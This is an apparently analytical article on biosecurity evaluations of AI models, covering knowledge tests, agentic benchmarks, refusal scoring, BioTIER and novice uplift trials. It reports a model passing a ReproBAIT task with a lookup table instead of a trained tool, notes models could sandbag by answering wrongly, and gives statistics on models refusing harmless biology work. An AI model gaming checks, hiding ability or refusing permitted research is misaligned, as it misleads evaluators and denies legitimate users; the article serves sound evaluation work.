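SecureBio has built two text-only tests modeled on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. These techniques are mostly harmless in themselves, but someone who can't carry them out is unlikely to get far with anything harder. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) bears more directly on biological risk, because its 100 questions cover practical work on a few groups of pathogens that another panel thought especially open to misuse.

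World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world possess. The model has to write its answers in its own words, so it can't get clues from a list of options. SecureBio marks each answer using a rubric, which lists points that a good answer must contain and points that it must not contain.

For example, suppose someone asks why a sourdough loaf came out dense, and the photographs show dough that has barely risen. The rubric might require the answer to say that the dough needed longer to ferment, and forbid advice to add more salt, which slows the yeast. Without the second rule, a model could list every known cause of dense bread to be sure of including the right one. The "must not" points rightly penalize this, because a baker who follows ten pieces of advice at once may end up with a worse loaf.

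An expert who writes a rubric has particular good answers in mind, so a model that solves the problem in another sound way may lose marks. This is more likely in a field where only a few people can tell whether an unexpected answer is right.

A pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on WCB in April 2026. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% on MBCT and 68% on WCB. SecureBio described the WCB result as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, roughly six points higher than the April checkpoint. The model may have changed before its release, or SecureBio may have run it differently, so a model's name is not enough to identify a result.

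A new model can also improve on some tests and get worse on others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology and slightly higher in human pathogens, but lower in molecular biology and on WCB. An executive who saw only the VCT chart would think the new model was better in every area of biology. All these scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, which can change the results considerably for models that refuse often.

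### Tests in which the model does the work

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai, who builds these tests at SecureBio, points out that VCT measures only a single exchange. The model answers a question that contains all the necessary information, whereas real research involves finding that information and trying again when an attempt fails.

Agentic benchmarks come closer to this. The evaluator gives the model a task, a sealed-off computer and some tools, such as a programming language, a web search or specialist biology software. The model issues a command and uses the result to choose the next one, until it submits an answer. A program called a harness passes the commands and results between the model and the computer. SecureBio has built or helped to build three such benchmarks, which differ in their tasks and in whom they compare the model with.

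| Benchmark | Type of task | Tools and conditions | Runs per task | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench | Three separate laboratory-related computing jobs | Programming tools, and a web search or simulator for some tasks | 10 | Software checks, with partial credit | 9 to 13 biologists per task |
| ABLE | Nine steps of one protein-design project | Web search, with biology software for some steps | 10 | Software checks, except for the plan, which another model marks against a rubric | 11 specialists on three of the steps |
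| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding a published biological AI tool | Training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without the internet | 3 | Performance of the copy as a share of the original's | The original tool |

Evaluators need to run each test several times because a model can take a different path each time. One early mistake, such as opening the wrong file, may spoil a whole run, and one successful run doesn't show whether the model succeeds every time or only once in ten attempts. Scoring the runs with software keeps the results consistent and lets evaluators test many models quickly.

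#### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that can be joined into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure. The third concerns the checks that commercial DNA suppliers run on orders.

For a human comparison, the team hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience who had also programmed in Python for at least two years. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The team barred them from using AI and checked for it by taking screenshots and comparing their work with AI-written answers. The biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks in total.

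All the models beat the median biologist on every task they did not refuse. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, and two of them got a perfect score in all ten runs. On the DNA-design task, the biologists averaged 0.33 and every model scored at least 0.70. The models did best on tasks with published instructions and worst on tasks where they had to devise their own approach.

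Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they framed every task as a programming problem, which suits a model better than a person, so this result doesn't prove that the models are better biologists. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with dedicated software or by hand, and some participants lost marks for errors in their code. A fairer comparison would let the experts use the tools they use at work. Participants also had no feedback between tasks, which might have helped them spend their time better. The groups were small too. Only nine people completed the robot task, so each accounts for 11 percentile points.

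The team also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. They gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, a webcam view of the robot and the instructions for a standard kit with harmless DNA. A human assistant loaded the programs the model wrote. If the robot's software rejected one, the assistant copied the error message back to the model and made no corrections herself. Sequencing showed that the DNA was correct in all three attempts.

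The model did better in the laboratory than it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it didn't always test its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep revising its program until it ran. A benchmark score can therefore be too low as well as too high. A model that fails through carelessness may succeed with help from someone who knows almost nothing but can paste in an error message. Three successes with a commercial kit are still weak evidence about longer work with less room for error, where a mistake may not produce an error message.

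#### ABLE

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use specialist AI tools to design proteins. Its nine tasks are based on a design project that has obvious peaceful uses but could also be misused, and the team withheld the details that would show how. In one task, the model plans the whole project. The other eight follow the project step by step, from finding information and preparing files to choosing a design tool, running it and picking the best results.

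Each step starts with the correct answers from the earlier ones, so that a mistake at step two doesn't spoil step three. This shows exactly where a model is weak, but it makes the project as a whole look easier than it is. To estimate the chance of getting through all eight steps, the team proposes multiplying the success rates. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to succeed at least once on every step. It had a perfect record on four of them, and succeeded in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of its runs on the others:

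0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

It would therefore complete the whole project without a mistake in less than 3% of attempts. That figure is probably too low for a user who can recognise a bad result and repeat the step, and about right for one who can't. An official told that "one model succeeded at every step" would get a very different impression from one told that it succeeded in "about one attempt in forty".

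The models were weakest at choosing a design strategy, the step that calls for the most biological judgement. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average on that step, 0.30 out of 1, and five of the eight models that attempted the tasks scored zero. Two open-weight models often stopped before using any tools. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.29 on running the design software but 0.97 in the runs where it didn't stop early, so it clearly had the ability, and better elicitation might have raised its average. Another open-weight model got the best score on one of the research steps while hardly using its tools, which suggests that it was reciting its training data.

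The eleven specialists attempted three of the tasks. They averaged 0.86 at running the design software, which only Claude Sonnet 4 equalled. They averaged 0.70 at ranking the finished designs, against about 0.9 for the two best models, and 0.55 at writing the plan, against 0.88. Specialists with the hands-on experience that the team preferred averaged 0.94 at running the software, while those who met only the minimum requirements averaged 0.72. A model that scored 0.86 would therefore be "above expert level" compared with the less experienced group but below it compared with the more experienced one.

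These results are for 2025 models. In its June 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat every earlier model on each ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

#### ReproBAIT

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of UK AISI and SecureBio, is the hardest of the three benchmarks. It tests whether a model can build a specialist biological AI tool for itself. Some developers of such tools keep their code private to prevent misuse, but this protects very little if a model can recreate the tool from a published description.

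Each model received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper about the tool. The team scored each model's copy of the tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one main measure. They mostly report the best of three attempts, on the reasonable assumption that someone who wanted the tool would try several times and keep the best result.

The models succeeded with the two simpler tools. All four produced copies of a molecule-design tool that performed about as well as the original, and Claude Opus 5's version of a tool for designing protein sequences reached 112.5% of the original's score. The team attributes the higher score to the model focusing on the one measure that counted, while the original developers cared about many things. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model's version was 12.5% better overall.

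The percentage scores were misleading for the third tool, which generates whole protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, the score for a perfect reproduction, without doing the task. The team inspected what it had built and found a lookup table that returned protein structures already known to science. Claude Opus 5 did train a real tool and scored 60% at best, but nearly all of its proteins lacked a structural feature that is common in nature and in the original tool's designs. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore count none of the attempts on this tool as a clear success.

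The failure also doesn't clearly show inability, because the time limit may have been too short for the structure tool. When the team ran the original developers' code for twelve hours on the same equipment, it scored 0% on the structure tool and 89% on the protein-sequence tool.

The models may also have seen the answers before, since two of the three tools have public code that could have been in their training data. Another model read the records of all 72 attempts and found clear signs of remembered details in 7 and possible signs in 17. Most of these involved the protein-sequence tool, the oldest of the three, so the high scores on that tool are weaker evidence of how a model would do with a secret one.

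The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. In a shorter side experiment, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with the standard harness and 0% with another, probably because its tool commands stopped working. A report of no capability may therefore reflect a software fault. Changing the harness made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

In November 2026, SecureBio measured scores between 77.9% and 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks for the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Before relying on such figures, a reader should find out whether anyone examined what the model built as well as its score.

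### Conversations with experts

Fixed tests can only detect what their designers thought to look for, so evaluators also have specialists question the model freely and follow up on whatever seems interesting or worrying. For GPT-5.5, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology spent about 22 hours questioning the model.

Testers found some abilities that no question with a fixed answer would have revealed. One biologist described a set of samples and a research aim and asked the model to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that researchers had carried out but not yet published. The model then correctly interpreted two figures from that study. This is better evidence of reasoning than a high score on old questions, because the model is unlikely to have seen the results in training. But it is only one study, and the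 biologist who chose it knew what a good answer would look like.

The conversations also revealed weaknesses. In one, the model misread a scientific paper and defended its mistake through further questions until the expert pointed it out. A single-question test would have recorded one error, but the conversation showed that the model could increasingly mislead a user, who would have to know the subject to notice. However, the model admitted more readily than earlier ones that it didn't know something or that its suggestion was only a starting point.

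The biologists could also judge who would benefit from the answers, which a percentage score doesn't show. GPT-5.5 tended to discuss sensitive subjects in general terms and withhold the practical details. SecureBio concluded that such answers would probably be of limited use to novices but might still help experienced people plan their work. The biologists also noticed that some answers contained sensitive information even after the model had steered the conversation towards something safer. A scoring program that counted those answers as refusals would have missed this.

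The later assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly mixed. SecureBio's experts thought the model meaningfully helped specialists but still needed a person to supply judgement and perspective. This is their professional opinion rather than a measurement, since nobody compared specialists working with and without the model.

Another team would find it difficult to repeat an expert's conversation with a model. The conversation depends on who is asking, because a specialist in one group of viruses will notice errors that a colleague in another field would miss. Each question follows from the last answer, and the model may answer differently the next time, so two conversations that begin with the same words can soon be about different things. There is no answer key, and two experts may disagree about whether an answer is impressive. SecureBio's biologists had trouble comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4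 because the two models had different safeguards. Two of the experts also could not assess GPT-5.5's knowledge of their specialities because it refused so many questions about them.

An evaluator could deal with some of these problems by having every expert start with the same few questions, hiding which model is which, and asking a second expert to judge the transcripts independently. This would take more time, which is scarce in a week-long assessment.

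Secrecy is harder to overcome, because the most important conversations are often unsafe to publish. Turner quotes an example from the GPT-6.2 system card, in which OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. They concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. OpenAI published this conclusion but not what the experts asked or what the model answered, so outsiders can't check it. They also can't tell from it how the model would do with a skilled attacker who asked more detailed questions.

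## What a score means when the model refuses

When a model declines a biology question, it may be unable to answer, or its developer may have trained it to refuse or put a filter in front of it. If the evaluator counts only correct answers, the model gets zero for that question in either case, so the score doesn't show whether it could have answered.

If the model can't answer the questions, they give its developer no reason to restrict access. If it can answer but refuses, the public's protection depends on the refusals, so the developer and security officials need to know how easily someone could get around them or remove them.

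The response doesn't always show whether the model was unable or unwilling to answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to protein-design requests, separates responses claiming that the model cannot do a task from those claiming that it should not. But a model may claim that it cannot do a task when it can, and it could also hide an ability by deliberately answering wrongly, which would not look like a refusal. Testing a version of the model without guardrails removes the refusals, but evaluators often don't have one, so they have to decide how to count the questions that the model refused.

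### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions. The model refuses 60 and answers the other 140, and 84 of its answers are correct.

| How the evaluator counts refusals | Calculation | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 84 ÷ 200 | 42% | How often a user of this version gets a correct answer |
| Left out | 84 ÷ 140 | 60% | How accurate the model is when it answers |
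| As correct | (84 + 60) ÷ 200 | 72% | The most it could have scored without refusing |

The 42% is the relevant figure for an executive who wants to know what the product will do for customers, provided that the evaluator tested the model with the safeguards it will have on release. For a capability threshold, the 72% is the cautious choice because it allows for the possibility that the model could have correctly answered every question it refused. The 60% is a refusal-corrected score, the kind SecureBio uses for its knowledge tests. SecureBio cautions that such scores don't describe how much help users can get from a model with production safeguards.

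The refusal-corrected score is also often taken as an estimate of what the model would score on the whole test if it stopped refusing. That works only if the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. If it could answer only 30% of the 60 refused questions correctly, it would score 102 out of 200, or 51%. If it could answer 90% of them correctly, it would score 69%. The 84 correct answers don't show which figure is closer.

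In biology, the questions a model refuses probably differ from the rest, because developers aim their safeguards at the most hazardous subjects. The questions it answers may be mostly harmless, while the threshold concerns the hazardous ones. The problem is worst when a model refuses nearly everything. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the test, whereas GPT-5.5 answered almost all of it. SecureBio fades the marks on its charts for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign above 90%.

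Even modest refusal rates can change which model scores higher. On World Class Bio, with refusals left out, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If refusals were counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% and GPT-5.5 about 51%. A reader comparing two models therefore needs the refusal rates as well as the scores.

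### One set of weights, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life scientists, on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, which reported the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the company did no further training for this version and changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. The effect of refusals is harder to isolate in the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because OpenAI had trained it further from GPT-5.5. A difference between those two models' scores could come from new knowledge as well as from fewer refusals.

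On the biological knowledge test that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Without credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate was about 20 percentage points higher and its score 15 points lower, which suggests that it could have answered most of the extra questions it refused. An official who saw only the scores would probably miss this and conclude that GPT-Rosalind-6, the scientists' model, knew more biology.

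OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training might mask. This moved GPT-Rosalind-6 from 78.3% to 85.0%, across the indicative threshold of 80% for High.

The increase of 6.7 points is smaller than the refusal rate of 9.4%. A likely reason is that OpenAI asked each question 32 times and scored the most common answer. If the model refuses a question in five attempts and answers it correctly in the other 27, the question already counts as correct, so the adjustment doesn't raise the score.

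Counting refusals as correct makes sense when checking whether a model has reached a threshold, because overestimating its ability leads to unneeded safeguards, which is usually better than leaving out needed ones. But the method only works when refusals are fairly rare. A model that refused every question would score 100% regardless of what it could do.

### Refusals that still help

All three methods treat each response as either a refusal or an answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model often gave something in between, sometimes declining a request and then supplying part of what it had declined to give. All its runs on the planning task in ABLE, the protein-design benchmark, contained a refusal, but many of the plans still met a good number of the marking criteria. On the DNA-screening task, it refused wholly or partly in 23% of runs but usually still submitted a partly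 correct answer.

A reader can sometimes tell from the numbers alone that a model earned points in runs where it refused. If a model refuses in eight runs out of ten and gives no help in those eight, its average score can't be above 20%. If the average is 35%, at least 15 of those percentage points must have come from runs in which it refused. SecureBio found this pattern on several ABLE tasks, where the raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal.

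The refusal-corrected score hides any help the model gives alongside a refusal, because SecureBio excludes every run that contains a refusal statement, even if the rest of the response earned marks. This left no runs to score for the planning task. Scoring those runs as zero would also hide the help. Telling an executive that the model "refused every time" would be true but would mislead them about what a user could obtain.

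Weidener and colleagues try to deal with this by sorting responses into five levels: the model does the task, does it with caveats and important omissions, switches to a narrower or altered task, refuses outright, or returns nothing usable. On the prompts with the riskiest targets, nine of the 18 leading models in their analysis tended to hedge but help, which a plain refusal rate would not show.

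Sorting responses still doesn't show whether the part a model supplied is dangerous. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether other AI models could reliably judge what information remained in an answer, and none met the standards set in advance. For now, someone who knows the subject has to read the responses, which is slow when a single benchmark produces thousands.

### BioTIER: testing the refusals themselves

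SecureBio built BioTIER to measure refusal instead of knowledge. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. The prompts fall into three groups:

| Group | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse general users |
| Research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | Refuse general users, but answer verified researchers |
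| Harmless biology, including general questions about sensitive subjects | 144 | Answer everyone |

In BioTIER, SecureBio gives a model each prompt ten times. If a filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models vote on whether the response contains the specific information the user asked for. A response that contains it counts as an answer even if it comes with warnings, and one that offers only general background counts as a refusal. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives the information would count as an answer in BioTIER but as a refusal in ABLE, whose rule is less strict.

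SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release in June 2026. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. If the 66% covers all 398 prompts in the first two groups, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse the equivalent of about 135 of them.

That figure alone doesn't show how serious the failures were. The second group has 149 prompts, so in principle all 135 failures could be on research questions that a verified scientist should be able to ask. This is unlikely, because most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered every prompt on one of the catastrophic topics. Still, a minister should ask for separate figures for the two groups before deciding how much the 66% matters.

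BioTIER also doesn't check whether an answer is correct, complete or usable. A weak model that gives a confident but useless reply fails a prompt just as a strong model that gives an accurate one does. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, had the lowest refusal rate of the 52 models, at 5.6%, but this doesn't make it the most dangerous. Each prompt is a single request with no follow-up, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model would keep refusing a user who keeps rewording the question.

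A fair comparison between two models also requires testing them with the same safeguards. In April, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 had its classifiers on.

### Why refusal rate misranks models

A model can get a perfect refusal rate on dangerous questions by refusing every question about biology. Marshall and colleagues therefore report results for the two halves of BioTIER side by side. The table adds the share of high-risk prompts each model refuses minus the share of safe prompts it refuses, which measures how well the model distinguishes between them.

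| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Safe prompts answered | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% | 36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 73 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% | 65 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on refusals and last on the difference. Its October figures come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

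Weidener and colleagues, of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, make the same argument with a better-controlled design. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in their target. The first request in each set targets a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a protein from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. If a model refuses the third request but not the first, the target must be the reason.

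Of the 19 models tested, Grok 4.20 best distinguished the harmless targets from the most tightly controlled ones, with a difference of 79 points, but it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 ranked first by refusal rate because it refused about 95% of all requests. Even if it refused every request about the two riskier kinds of target, it must also have refused about 85% of requests about the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 separated the groups much less well than earlier versions did. It refused no more of the risky requests than they did, so the change came mostly from refusing more harmless ones.

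This study also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal in its riskiest group of prompts as a success. That group still consists of plausible research requests, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which a scientist might want in order to make an antidote. As a firmer check, the study included 15 more prompts that asked openly for something harmful. Seven models refused these in all 75 attempts, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. Those three also had very low refusal rates on the harmless requests, but since they rarely refused the openly harmful ones either, this clearly wasn't a sign of good judgement.

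Combining the two rates into one number also requires deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. Subtracting one rate from the other gives both kinds equal weight. xAI cites a score for Grok 4.6 that uses the harmonic mean, an average that falls sharply when either rate is low. For Claude Opus 5.5 in October, an ordinary average of the two BioTIER rates would be 68%, and the harmonic mean would be 54%. Neither formula can determine whether one dangerous answer is worse than a hundred pointless refusals, so an official who thinks it is should look at the two rates separately.

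### The cost to legitimate biologists

Most models rarely refuse harmless biology questions. In the BioTIER study, most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the safe prompts, and the main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Using a different set of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that Anthropic's safeguards blocked 33.1% of the questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The providers of Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini blocked none.

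How much a refusal matters depends on how the biologist uses the model. Someone reading about a virus can look elsewhere, but in an automated project with many steps, one refusal may stop all the later ones. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of steps at random, a ten-step project has about a 60% chance of finishing (0.95¹⁰). Weidener and colleagues therefore think a laboratory choosing a model for such work is also choosing an access policy, usually without good evidence of what that policy is.

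BioTIER probably overstates how often a model would refuse an ordinary biologist, because 10 of its 24 safe topics are deliberately close to the boundary with unsafe ones, and the wrongly refused prompts cluster there. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models more often refuse conceptual questions, while other developers' models mainly refuse practical ones. Some of this may reflect reasonable disagreement about where the boundary should be. SecureBio set the boundary for BioTIER, and a company that treats more topics as unsafe will get a lower score for answering safe questions even if its safeguards work as it intended.

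Strict refusals are easier to justify when they keep information from someone who can't get it elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, so a user refused by one model can usually find another that will reply. Critics can fairly say that strict safeguards burden researchers while attackers switch models. Their argument is weaker than that count makes it seem, because BioTIER doesn't check the replies and open-weight models are still less capable than the leading closed ones. A refusal from the strongest model may therefore withhold help that the others can't give.

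Vetting users is one way to reduce the burden that refusals place on legitimate researchers. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations that can show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and proper control over who has access. They must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it guides experiments or publications. This is close to what Marshall and colleagues recommend for their second group of prompts. Vetting doesn't help a biologist whose institution doesn't qualify or never applies.

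Some evidence suggests that developers can improve filters without giving up safety. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of safe prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of hazardous ones. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with little change in how it handled safe ones.

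Other models refused less often over the same two months. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Several of these changes, including those in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, appear to come from the filters around the model, which a company can adjust at any time without releasing a new model. A refusal rate in a system card may be out of date within weeks, so anyone who quotes it to a minister should give the date of the test and check whether SecureBio has run it again.

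## Studies of whether people do better with the model

Benchmarks and refusal tests measure only the model's behavior, but an attack would need a person who can use its answers. A novice may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or understand a correct answer and still spoil the experiment. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to compare people who attempt a task with the model against people who attempt it without.

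### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, one group works with the model and a comparison group works without it, usually with the internet alone. Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, the most confident might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or their confidence had caused a difference in results.

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use a harmless stand-in task that calls for similar skills. They also choose the main outcome in advance and ideally record it in a public register, because a long study measures many things and some will favour the model by luck. If a model makes no difference and researchers check twenty independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

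Participants can also do worse with a model than without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Researchers can express a result as an absolute difference or as a ratio. If 2% of people succeed without a model and 4% succeed with it, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If the figures are 40% and 42%, the difference is the same but the ratio is 1.05. The ratio is easier to connect to risk because the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. From the difference, an official can see how many more people in every hundred would manage the task. Either figure can mislead if it is reported without the two original percentages, and a ratio sounds most dramatic when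 very few people succeed.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

By early 2025, the best models were outscoring most virologists on written questions. A researcher recalled in a post for METR (2026) that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. The researcher then helped to test this in a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

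Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half had studied biological subjects, so the group was closer to the novices described in OpenAI's High threshold than to the general public.

All participants received four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For the second group, Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

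Participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedure, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, were measuring small volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Active Site chose unrelated, harmless materials for each task so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

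The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference of 1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

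Most of the other results favour the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met the standard when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection. The team also tested four tasks separately without tightening the standard to account for this, and checked only for improvement. Checking for harm as well would roughly double the P values.

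For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more of the model group than of the internet group got that far. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the results as a positive trend. The count of steps makes the trend look stronger than it is, because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a few people who start quickly can put their group ahead at every step of that task.

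Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it uses far more of the laboratory results than the registered outcome, which rests on nine successes.

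Outsiders can check this trial more thoroughly than they can check most uplift studies. Active Site registered its plan, published its analysis code and had staff assess the samples without knowing which group each came from. The main reservation is that one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

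### Why the trial leaves the question open

Saying that AI "made no significant difference" means only that the result could easily have arisen by chance, but an official may take it to mean that AI made no difference. Both intervals include 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling).

The trial was too small to do better with so few successes. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone and a model raises this to 12%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

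n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that a study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With these figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353

A trial would therefore need about 350 people per group, or about 280 with a test like Active Site's that looks only for improvement. Active Site's trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

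The trial had less statistical power than the team had planned. Based on pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The team and the people surveyed all underestimated how hard novices would find it to assemble DNA and produce a virus.

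The trial is still informative about large effects. The upper end of both intervals is 2.62, so it is unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices five times as successful at this kind of work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it gives officials some idea of how large a result should alarm them.

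The participants' experiences partly explain why the models did not help more. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and got workable instructions for growing cells, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

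Many biologists expected the main obstacle to be a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations done for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because a developer can correct bad advice much more easily than it can give users practical skill. The researchers also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Novices would probably do better with those models, but the more accurate advice alone doesn't show how much better.

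### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a second study from February 2026, found much larger effects with models of the same generation. (This is not the Zhang who compared developers' descriptions of threat actors.) The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Most of the team came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

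Ten of the participants had backgrounds outside science, such as English or philosophy. Over two months they answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one computing task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

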